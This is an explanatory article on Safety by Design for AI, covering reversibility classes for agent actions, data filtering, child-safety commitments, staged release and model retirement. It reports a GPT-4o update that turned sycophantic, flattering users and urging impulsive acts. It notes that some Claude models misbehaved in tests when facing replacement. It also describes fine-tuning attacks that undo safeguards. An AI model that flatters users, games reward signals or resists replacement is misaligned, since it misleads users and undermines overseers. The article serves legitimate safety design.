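# Safety by Design and the handling of irreversible actions in AI systems

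## What Safety by Design means

Safety by Design is the practice of building protection against foreseeable harm into a product from its first design, instead of adding fixes after something goes wrong. The maker is responsible for that protection. Dan Hendrycks gives the example of elevator brakes in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). The brakes sit on the outside of the cabin, and only the tension in the cables holds them open. If the cables break, the brakes clamp onto the rails in the shaft without anyone having to notice the fault or press a button.

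Much of the recent AI work on Safety by Design concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, not only by producing text. An agent acts through tool calls, which are individual requests to outside software, such as to edit a file or send a payment. Unlike a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph, an agent that makes the wrong tool call can empty a database or pay a stranger, and the action may be impossible to reverse.

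### Three traditions

Safety engineers, regulators of online services and some AI researchers all use the phrase, for related but different things.

Safety engineering contributes an order of preference among safeguards: remove the hazard, then guard against what remains, then warn. An annex to the European Union's machinery regulation writes this order into law. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or, where they cannot, minimise the risk through the design itself. They must then add protective measures, and then inform users about any remaining risk. ISO (2003), the international standards body, explained the reason for this order in a since-replaced edition of its machine-safety standard. Features of the machine itself tend to keep working, whereas guards fail, and people bypass them and do not always follow instructions.

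The order applies, for example, to an agent that tidies a company's shared folders and can delete files. The hazard is the loss of a file that somebody needed. The designer removes this hazard by replacing the delete tool with one that moves files to an archive folder, which an employee empties later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that each agent should have only the tools its role requires.

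If the job requires deletion, the designer adds guards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that a person explicitly approve file deletions before they happen. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the file before the agent deletes it, so that the company can restore it. A saved copy is the wrong guard when the purpose is to destroy the data, as with customer records that a company must erase. Last, the designer adds a warning that the agent deletes files, including which ones nobody can restore. The warning protects only the people who read it and act on it in time.

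Agents give developers a further reason to start at the top of the list. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering actions at runtime usually cannot make an agent safe if it already has broad access, and notes that some harms become irreversible once the action executes. Developers cannot always eliminate the hazard, though. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the same order to the most capable general-purpose models, points out that training a model on human preferences still leaves some risk of harmful output. Developers have to make that remaining hazard less likely or less severe.

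Regulators of online services adopted the phrase "Safety by Design" for a different kind of harm, much of it abuse between users of a platform. The best-known version comes from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which began consulting on it in 2018. In the regulator's *Safety by Design*, commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares it to car safety. She writes that drivers almost take seat belts for granted more than fifty years after the campaign for them began, while the online world "was built for speed".

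The regulator sets out three principles. Under service provider responsibility, the burden of safety never falls on the user alone, so the company assesses risks before launch and names the people accountable for them. User empowerment and autonomy covers tools that let people manage their own safety, with the strictest privacy and safety settings on by default and a way to appeal decisions. Under transparency and accountability, companies should publish how they enforce their own rules, including a yearly assessment of reported abuse. TSPA's *SbD*, a guide from a professional body for people who work on platform safety, draws on both eSafety's list and Privacy by Design, a set of principles that a Canadian privacy regulator first proposed.

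Australia has since drawn on this guidance in legislation. The communications minister said in 2024 that safety-by-design principles would inform a planned duty of care for digital businesses (WUSF, 2024). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the bill passed on 25 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the services the legislation covers.

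AI researchers use "safe by design" or "safe by construction" for systems whose safety should follow from their structure rather than from filters placed around them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) summarises an argument by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that human-like agency in AI may reproduce human tendencies such as deception in pursuit of self-interest. A system without that kind of agency would lack this hazard. Researchers also hope to prove mathematically that a system has the properties its designers want. But the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reported that existing methods could certify robustness only against narrow classes of attack and did not scale to large neural networks, which left developers dependent on testing.

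### Eight design principles

Hendrycks takes eight principles from safety engineering and applies them both to AI systems and to the organisations that build them:

1. Redundancy gives each critical job more than one component able to do it, so an AI facing a moral decision might let several moral theories negotiate and vote instead of obeying one.
2. Transparency means that operators understand a system well enough to work with it safely, which for AI calls for research into how a model reaches its decisions.
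3. Separation of duties prevents any single party from misusing the whole system, for instance by dividing a complex process among several narrow AI models.
4. Least privilege gives a system only the access its present task needs, so an agent that sorts documents gets no administrator rights and no internet connection.
5. Fail-safes bring a system to a harmless state when something breaks, as when an AI stops acting because its confidence in its own decisions has dropped below a set level.
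6. Antifragility means that a system grows stronger through failure, as an AI might if it went on learning from its bad decisions after release.
7. Negative feedback mechanisms damp a change before it escalates, so a monitor that detects an AI gaining too much power might disconnect it from the internet or reset it to an earlier version.
8. Defence in depth combines several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail, as when a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and also monitors it after release.

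Hendrycks warns that some of these principles can do harm in the wrong system. Antifragility is the clearest case. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and the company took it offline after 16 hours. With defence in depth, Hendrycks suggests that an added layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk. Three such layers would leave a thousandth of the original risk, but only if they do not fail together.

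### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of its task, such as deleting someone's photographs while freeing disk space for a program. Some side effects are irreversible, but the principal can reverse others in seconds, and an agent can also do something irreversible that its principal asked for, such as publishing a report.

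An action is reversible if the principal can fully restore the earlier state with the means at hand. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) breaks this into three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first condition. So the same deletion may be reversible for an administrator who controls the backups but not for an employee who has to ask for them.

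A compensable action is one that the principal cannot reverse exactly but can offset at a bounded cost, as a refund offsets a charge. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines it similarly, as an action that has no exact inverse but can be followed by another that leaves the world in an acceptable state. If no such follow-up action exists, or its cost is prohibitive, the original action is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* also distinguishes the agent's state from the state of the world. An operator can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point, but this does not reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

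Sources draw the boundaries differently, for example when an agent sends a message by mistake. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats an erroneous notification as compensable, because a cancellation can follow it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes every sent email as irreversible, because the system cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Waghmare and Sufi also class intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Treating the message as compensable is reasonable if it gave a wrong meeting time, but plainly wrong if it leaked a password or a medical record. Reversibility depends on the consequence of an action rather than the command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) illustrates this with a software example, in which reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a release.

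Irreversibility matters to a designer because trial and error works only where someone can correct the errors. An agent that gets 99.9% of its decisions right averages one mistake per thousand, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a thousand decisions is about 63%. The designer can learn what to fix from any of these mistakes. The principal loses only some time if the mistake is reversible, but if it destroyed the only copy of something, the loss is permanent. Hendrycks expresses the same point as an equation, in which the risk from a hazard is its probability times its severity times people's exposure and vulnerability to it. A common extension divides the result by people's capacity to recover. As that capacity approaches zero, the risk grows without limit, however small the probability. Hendrycks calls the extreme case, in which the whole system is permanently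 destroyed, a "risk of ruin".

### Howell's objection

Safety by Design is defined in terms of foreseeable harm, and critics doubt how much harm anyone can foresee. Howell (2026), in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, raises this objection to Australia's law barring children under 16 from holding social media accounts, though the article is not about AI agents. The eSafety Commissioner has compared online services to playgrounds, where good equipment does more for safety than warning signs. Howell replies that the first playgrounds had no safety matting. Makers and users of anything new discover its effects together, and effective rules have come from that experience. Safeguards also have unexpected effects, as when children who learned to play on heavily protected equipment became overconfident and were hurt elsewhere. Howell prefers explicit prohibitions once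 harm to a particular group is evident, with some of the duty on users and parents.

Howell's premise holds for AI at least as well as for playgrounds. The National Academies report accepts that some risks appear only once a system is in use, and that systems working in open environments will meet things absent from their training data. But the objection applies mainly to removing hazards, which requires knowing what they are. Limiting damage and keeping recovery possible require much less foresight. Hendrycks's example is the *Titanic*, which had watertight compartments meant to prevent a sinking but too few lifeboats. A lifeboat is useful whatever sinks the ship. Similarly, a backup restores a deleted file whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, obeyed an attacker or hit a software bug, and an agent without access to payments cannot spend money, even for a reason nobody foresaw.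 An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, advises developers to assume that their system will fail. Learning by doing, the method Howell prefers, also depends on early failures that people can survive and repair.

This reply is stronger for agents than for the social media services Howell had in mind, because a deleted file can be restored, while a teenager harmed by months of use can't be returned to an earlier state. Even with agents, the designer has to anticipate the kinds of loss that matter, since a backup can't undo the leak of a secret. The playground point about overconfidence also applies to agents, because a person who trusts the undo button may check the agent's work less carefully.

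## Building safety in from training data to retirement

A developer gathers data for an AI model, trains it, tests it, releases it, operates it and eventually retires it. Mistakes usually become harder to correct as this process goes on. Deleting a document from a dataset takes a moment, but removing what a model has learned from that document may mean retraining the model from scratch. Once other people have their own copies of the model, the developer cannot correct those copies.

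### Filtering the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they process enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Later training, for example to refuse dangerous requests, leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something fail after an attacker trains the model a little further. Leaving the dangerous text out of pretraining removes the hazard itself, which is what safety engineers prefer to do first.

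In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model used all the text, and the others used filtered versions. A keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then clear flagged documents that were harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

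The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model can beat chance on such questions without knowing the facts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

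The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred training steps, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

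Filtering does not stop a model from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract. This is a serious gap for agents, which can often search the web. They respond that a person with a search tool could use it without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is less convincing for a capable agent, which might also combine and interpret the documents it finds.

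Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few harmful sentences. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The effect of token filtering grew with model size. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which is evidence against the common worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

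Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither measured whether a person could do more harm with the model's help. Still, the results favour filtering too much over filtering too little, because a developer can supply missing material later but may have to retrain the model if too little was removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the removed material. Filtering helps only with harms that depend on specialised knowledge, so it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

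### The Thorn commitments

The best-documented industry promises about training data concern child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools to detect such material, drew them up with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) extends the idea of Safety by Design to the whole life of a model, under three headings:

- **Develop:** source training data responsibly, test the model repeatedly for its ability to produce abuse material, and mark its output so that investigators can tell generated images from photographs of real victims.
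- **Deploy:** guard the product against abusive use, assess models before hosting them, and publish information about their child-safety measures.
- **Maintain:** remove harmful models and services from platforms and search results, keep researching new threats, and continue to detect and remove abuse material.

Thorn recommends that developers know where their training data comes from and avoid sources known to contain abuse material. They should scan the rest, remove any abuse material they find and report it to the authorities. Scanning usually relies on hashing, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images. But a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two and produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Thorn therefore advises developers of open models to keep the two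 kinds of content out of the same training data.

Eleven companies signed up to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They also promised to report on their progress. Thorn's first annual progress report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, relies on the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not audit. Companies could answer a survey or point to reports they had already published. Thorn listed unfinished work only for companies that agreed to that analysis, so the absence of listed unfinished work is weak evidence that a company kept its promises.

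The report nevertheless records clear shortfalls. Anthropic was still setting up its system for matching training images against known abuse material. Metaphysic, which makes generative video for film studios, had not begun consistent stress testing. Mistral said it had audited all its datasets, but according to a footnote, the figure refers to its nudity filter. Thorn warns in its one-year summary that filters for adult content can miss abuse material. It also found almost no marking of output from openly released models and no meaningful measures yet against the misuse of agents.

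Thorn's (2025) quarterly updates on three smaller signatories show uneven effort. In October 2024, Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, and Metaphysic both reported no progress since July, citing other priorities. In January 2025, Civitai reported that it had removed 183 models optimised for producing abuse images, but it still did not assess new models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had listed in July 2024. Thorn then moved to annual reporting, and as of August 2026 its progress page listed only the first annual report.

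*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, says that Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items of this material in its AI training data during 2025. The reports went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such material. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, mostly from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in 2024. Amazon said it removed the material before training and deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives.

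Amazon met the commitments on detection and removal. But it could not say where the material came from, and an NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable" because nobody could use them to trace an offender or find a child. Other large companies made far fewer reports, with more detail. A developer can rescan a dataset at any time, but it may be impossible to find out later where a file came from if nobody recorded it. The data collection process therefore has to be designed to record each file's source.

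The wider problem would remain even if every signatory complied, because many developers never signed. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It did not link them to particular signatories.

### Training and testing

Training shapes a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals might measure correctness, safety or whether users liked the answer. Their relative weights shape the final behaviour, so a small change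 to one signal can weaken another.

Until release, a developer that has kept earlier versions of a model can go back to one and lose only time and money, so training is a good time to look for faults. Thorn recommends running stress tests throughout development and feeding the findings back into training, instead of testing once just before launch. Google told Thorn that it had written over 19,000 adversarial prompts for child-safety tests, and that it evaluated more than 700,000 responses in its 2024 exercises.

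Meta pointed out to Thorn that American law forbids creating abuse images, even to test a safety system. Thorn suggests an indirect test, which checks whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic images of children, because a model that can do both might be able to combine them.

OpenAI puts each candidate model through several checks before release. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also try to provoke harmful behaviour. Finally, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

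### Staged release and the GPT-4o rollback

That small trial is the first step of a staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a few people, watches what happens and then widens access. A fault found early affects few users. In April 2025, though, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, passed its trial and went out to all users even though it had a serious fault.

The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

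OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial. Training and the trial shared a weakness, so these two layers of defence failed together. A longer trial with the same measurements might have increased confidence in the wrong model.

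OpenAI withdrew the update in steps:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete. |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
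| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback was complete for free users, and paying users were due to follow later that day. |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that changing the system prompt was a quick but partial fix. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier model and ran every copy of the new one on computers it controlled. It restored the service but could not undo what people had already done on the new model's advice. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. Letting concerns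 block a launch is probably the most important of these changes, because in April the company had a warning and its process allowed it to override that warning.

### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights private and let people use the model over the internet, as most leading companies do. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. If OpenAI had published the sycophantic version, it could have offered a corrected one, but it could not have made anybody switch. O'Brien and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public can download it.

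Publishing weights is an irreversible action by the definitions used here, because removing a model from a website prevents new downloads from that site but leaves existing copies untouched. Publishing also removes several of the developer's other safeguards. A company that hosts a model can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests and ban users, but people who download the weights can run the model unobserved and train its refusals away. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights before publication, which is why O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering for open models in particular.

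There is still a good case for publishing model weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite greater transparency, open research and less concentration of power. Few researchers can afford to train a large model, but published weights let them study one directly and find flaws that its developer missed. *Deep Ignorance* released its models for this reason. Users also benefit because published weights cannot be recalled. A hospital that has built a tool on downloaded weights can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes the model's behaviour.

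The risk a release adds depends partly on what is already available. If people can download an equally capable model, another one may change little. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. That gap gives open developers some time to learn from the misuse of hosted models with similar abilities, if the companies hosting them report it.

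A developer who is unsure can host a model first and publish the weights later, but cannot recall weights once they are published. Waiting delays the benefits of openness, while publishing too early could cause a permanent loss. This is a good reason to offer models with new and dangerous capabilities as a hosted service for a trial period, but a weak reason to hold back models that add little to what anyone can already download. In its one-year summary, Thorn asks developers who do publish to clean the training data, test for misuse and give users a way to report problems, as they would with a closed model.

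### Operating the model under Australia's rules

Once a model is in use, its operator can still change its instructions, restrict its features, replace it or switch it off, but only if someone has built in these options. The Australian Government's AI standard for its own agencies therefore requires them to design systems that log faults, recover automatically to a safe state, disengage safely and let a person take over.

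Australia also regulates private operators. In 2025 its online-safety regulator registered six industry-written codes, which cover generative AI services and companion chatbots among other products and took effect in March 2026. The eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* explains that the codes are meant to protect children from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant cited anecdotal reports of children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with AI companions.

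Services whose purpose includes distributing pornography or other high-impact material must check that their users are adults. App stores must rate apps properly and check users' ages before they download an app rated 18+. Services must also give all Australians tools to limit their own exposure, and must weigh how age checks affect privacy. A chatbot's designer therefore has to decide early what the chatbot can discuss and with whom, because adding an age check later may mean rebuilding the sign-up process. Inman Grant argues for prevention on the grounds that children cannot "unsee" what they have seen.

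A company that breaches a direction to comply may face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Outsiders can test an age check by trying to get past it, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot reliably avoids encouraging self-harm over weeks of private conversation. To check that, a regulator needs access to the company's records.

The digital duty of care, which parliament passed in November 2026, would go further. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, published in May 2026 while ministers were still drafting the bill, sets out what they intended. Providers would have to:

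- assess the risk of serious harm at least once a year, and whenever they make a significant change to the service;
- put measures in place against the harms they can reasonably foresee, including harms from AI features;
- check whether those measures work, and improve them if they do not.

The paper describes a duty to maintain effective systems. A provider would not be liable for a single harmful answer, but frequent failures could count as evidence of a breach. If the regulator had good reason to suspect a systemic failure, it could order an independent audit at the company's expense. The Thorn commitments do not provide for this. The government had in mind maximum penalties on the scale of those in competition law, which were recently raised to A$100 million.

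The rule on significant changes could matter most for AI, because a developer can change a chatbot's character overnight without adding a feature. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Under a duty like Australia's, a company would need a way to tell when such an update requires a new risk assessment. The paper proposed that the law take effect twelve months after it passes. The duty would then begin in late 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

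### Retiring the model

Developers retire models because newer ones are better and old ones cost money to run. Switching off a hosted model becomes irreversible only when the developer deletes the last copy of its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models.

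Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant interests, though the company is uncertain about this. It also hoped to reduce a safety risk, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when facing replacement.

Keeping the weights makes it possible to correct a mistaken retirement. If a replacement turns out to have a hidden fault, the developer can bring back its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Investigators can also re-examine an old model if someone discovers harm years later. But only Anthropic can restore a retired Claude model. It did not promise to keep old models available, so for a customer who depends on one, retirement may still be final.

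Keeping old weights creates a security risk. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the company's controls, and the company could not recall the copy. Stored weights therefore need protection for as long as they exist. Deletion is sometimes the right choice, for instance if a developer discovers that an image model has learned to reproduce illegal pictures of real children. If the developer has already published the weights, it can delete its own copy and stop supporting the model, but it cannot stop other people from using theirs.

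## Working out which actions cannot be undone

To limit an agent's irreversible actions, a designer first has to find them by going through everything the agent can do, working out what each action changes, and asking whether the principal could restore the earlier state. For example, a small car-rental firm might use an agent to answer customers, manage bookings and handle payments. Most of the agent's work is harmless, but some mistakes would cause damage the firm cannot repair.

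### What makes a harm irreversible

Some losses are physical. If the agent unlocks a car for the wrong person, who then wrecks it, the firm can't restore the car from the photographs it took beforehand. Deleting the only copy of a file causes a similar loss.

Other harms come from disclosure. When the agent emails a scan of a driving licence to the wrong customer, the firm keeps its own copy but can no longer control who sees it. Deleting the message afterwards does not undo the disclosure if the customer has read it.

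A change can also become permanent because people act on it. Suppose the agent enters the wrong pickup time in a booking. An employee can correct the entry in seconds, but the customer may already have changed a flight to match it.

Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A firm might be able to cancel a card payment in the afternoon but not after it settles overnight, and a storage service might keep deleted files for thirty days before erasing them. Such an action may be irreversible by the time anyone notices a mistake, so the designer has to ask how soon somebody would notice.

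Each of these cases fails one of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The deleted file has no record, the firm cannot rebuild the wrecked car from its photographs, and outsiders have read the licence and acted on the pickup time. Either the record or the power to restore it can expire, so the scheme has an optional field for how long an undo remains possible.

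### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what recovery would take, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
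| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the consequence | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, availability and physical state, even when they are easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi list this as one of the scheme's limitations. Whether an R3 action is irreversible in practice depends on whether the principal would pay for the recovery.

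An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. If an agent edits a well-backed-up booking and sends the customer's address to an advertiser in the same call, the whole action is R4. The scheme makes an exception for incidental notifications, such as the automatic message a colleague gets when somebody edits a shared document. Without this exception, many ordinary edits would be classed as R4. But an automatic message can leak a secret as thoroughly as a deliberate one, and Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary of this exception needs clearer guidance.

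Any action that nobody has classified counts as R4. This makes an incomplete list safe but causes needless interruptions. For example, if a supplier renames a tool overnight, the agent has to ask before using it until someone updates the list. A firm may lower an action's class to suit its own systems if it records the reason, but it may never lower the class of a disclosure.

The classes describe calls that succeed as requested, so they do not cover a tool that malfunctions. They also do not measure severity. For example, a mistaken charge is compensable, but a customer may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives.

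### Eight tools of a car-rental agent

Classification starts with a complete list of tools, including anything the agent can reach through another tool. A tool that runs arbitrary commands on a computer can do almost anything, so it belongs in R4. For each tool, the designer writes down everything a successful call changes, based on what the tool does rather than its name. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for coding agents, describes a tool for freeing disk space that sounds routine but deletes the stored files of every project on the machine, even if the user asked about only one.

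The designer then checks the three conditions, counting only the access that the principal already has, and lets the worst effect set the class. For the car-rental firm, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `search_cars` | R0 | It only lists the cars that are free. |
| `edit_note` | R1 | The booking system keeps every version of a staff note, the agent can write the old one back, and customers cannot see it. |
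| `charge_card` | R2 | A refund offsets the charge, and the firm loses a known fee. |
| `cancel_booking` | R3 | Another customer may take the car, and an employee may have to ring other branches for a replacement. |
| `immobilise_car` | R4 | The agent can let the car start again within seconds, but the renter may already be stranded somewhere dangerous. |
| `export_records` | R1 or R4 | The class depends on where the agent sends the records. |
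| `email_customer` | R4 | Nobody can make the customer forget the message. |
| `delete_photos` | R4 | The photographs of damage are the firm's only evidence in a dispute, and it has no backup. |

`export_records` has two classes because its consequences depend on its destination argument. A copy in the firm's own archive folder is easy to delete and hidden from outsiders, but one sent to an outside address cannot be recalled. The designer should start from R4 and lower the class only if the destination exactly matches the archive folder. A rule that lowered it whenever the address did not look suspicious would fail on any outside address the designer had not anticipated. Waghmare and Sufi describe a similar problem in databases, where a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may still call a function that changes data.

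Whether `cancel_booking` is compensable depends on whether another car is available, which its arguments do not show. The firm could rebook the customer at once on a quiet Tuesday, but it may have no car left on a holiday weekend. A designer who cannot check the fleet before each call has to assume that the cancellation is not compensable.

An action's class can also change with the firm's arrangements. Backing up the damage photographs would move `delete_photos` to R1 if the agent could restore them itself, or to R3 if it had to ask an administrator. `charge_card` belongs in R2 only if the firm caps the amount, because a refund may not make up for the consequences of a very large charge.

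The suggested policy fits `email_customer` badly, since the agent would need permission for every routine booking confirmation.

### The registry and the labels suppliers write

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Under this standard, a supplier's server offers tools, and the program that runs the agent connects to that server as a client.

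They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. About three in five tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible and fewer than a quarter are restorable or compensable. If that is roughly right, a designer cannot count on an undo for most tools that change something. But these are draft judgments made with AI help, and the percentages don't account for how often agents use each tool.

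The protocol already has labels of its own. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four yes-or-no "hints" that a supplier can attach to a tool:

- whether it only reads;
- whether its changes may be destructive;
- whether a client can safely repeat the same call;
- whether it deals with outside parties.

The defaults are pessimistic, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy things, may not be safe to repeat and may reach outsiders. None of the hints covers who could reverse an action or what reversing it would take. An action that is safe to repeat may still be irreversible. For example, deleting the same file twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but the file may be impossible to recover.

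Suppliers write the hints, and a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. When the protocol's developers discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. The developers compromised by calling every label a hint and telling clients to distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server. The project recommends using the hints to decide when to show a warning, and leaves guarantees to network controls and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running software.

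Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into R-classes to compare them with their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, other tools that deal with outside parties became R4, and the rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the two classes differed for 118 of them, about a quarter. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the more lenient one for 33.

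Read-only tools account for most of the agreement. The labels matched for only 83 of the 178 comparable tools that change something according to the registry. Suppliers had marked ten tools as read-only that Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible. If a firm required approval at R2 and above, switching from the registry to the hints would remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41.

These figures show that the hints leave out information a designer needs. The translation never produces R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were bound to mismatch. In the other cases, we cannot tell from the figures which label is right, because Waghmare and Sufi wrote both the registry and the translation. Their software gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules about arguments, but the expected answers came from those same rules.

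A review of 150 tools is more informative, though it was not independent. Sufi was the only reviewer, and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 51% of the tools he reviewed, but agreement varied widely by class. They matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. He rated the other 30 R1 tools as harder to recover from than the registry did. The review included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of those in R0, which lowered the overall figure. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise it to about 74%.

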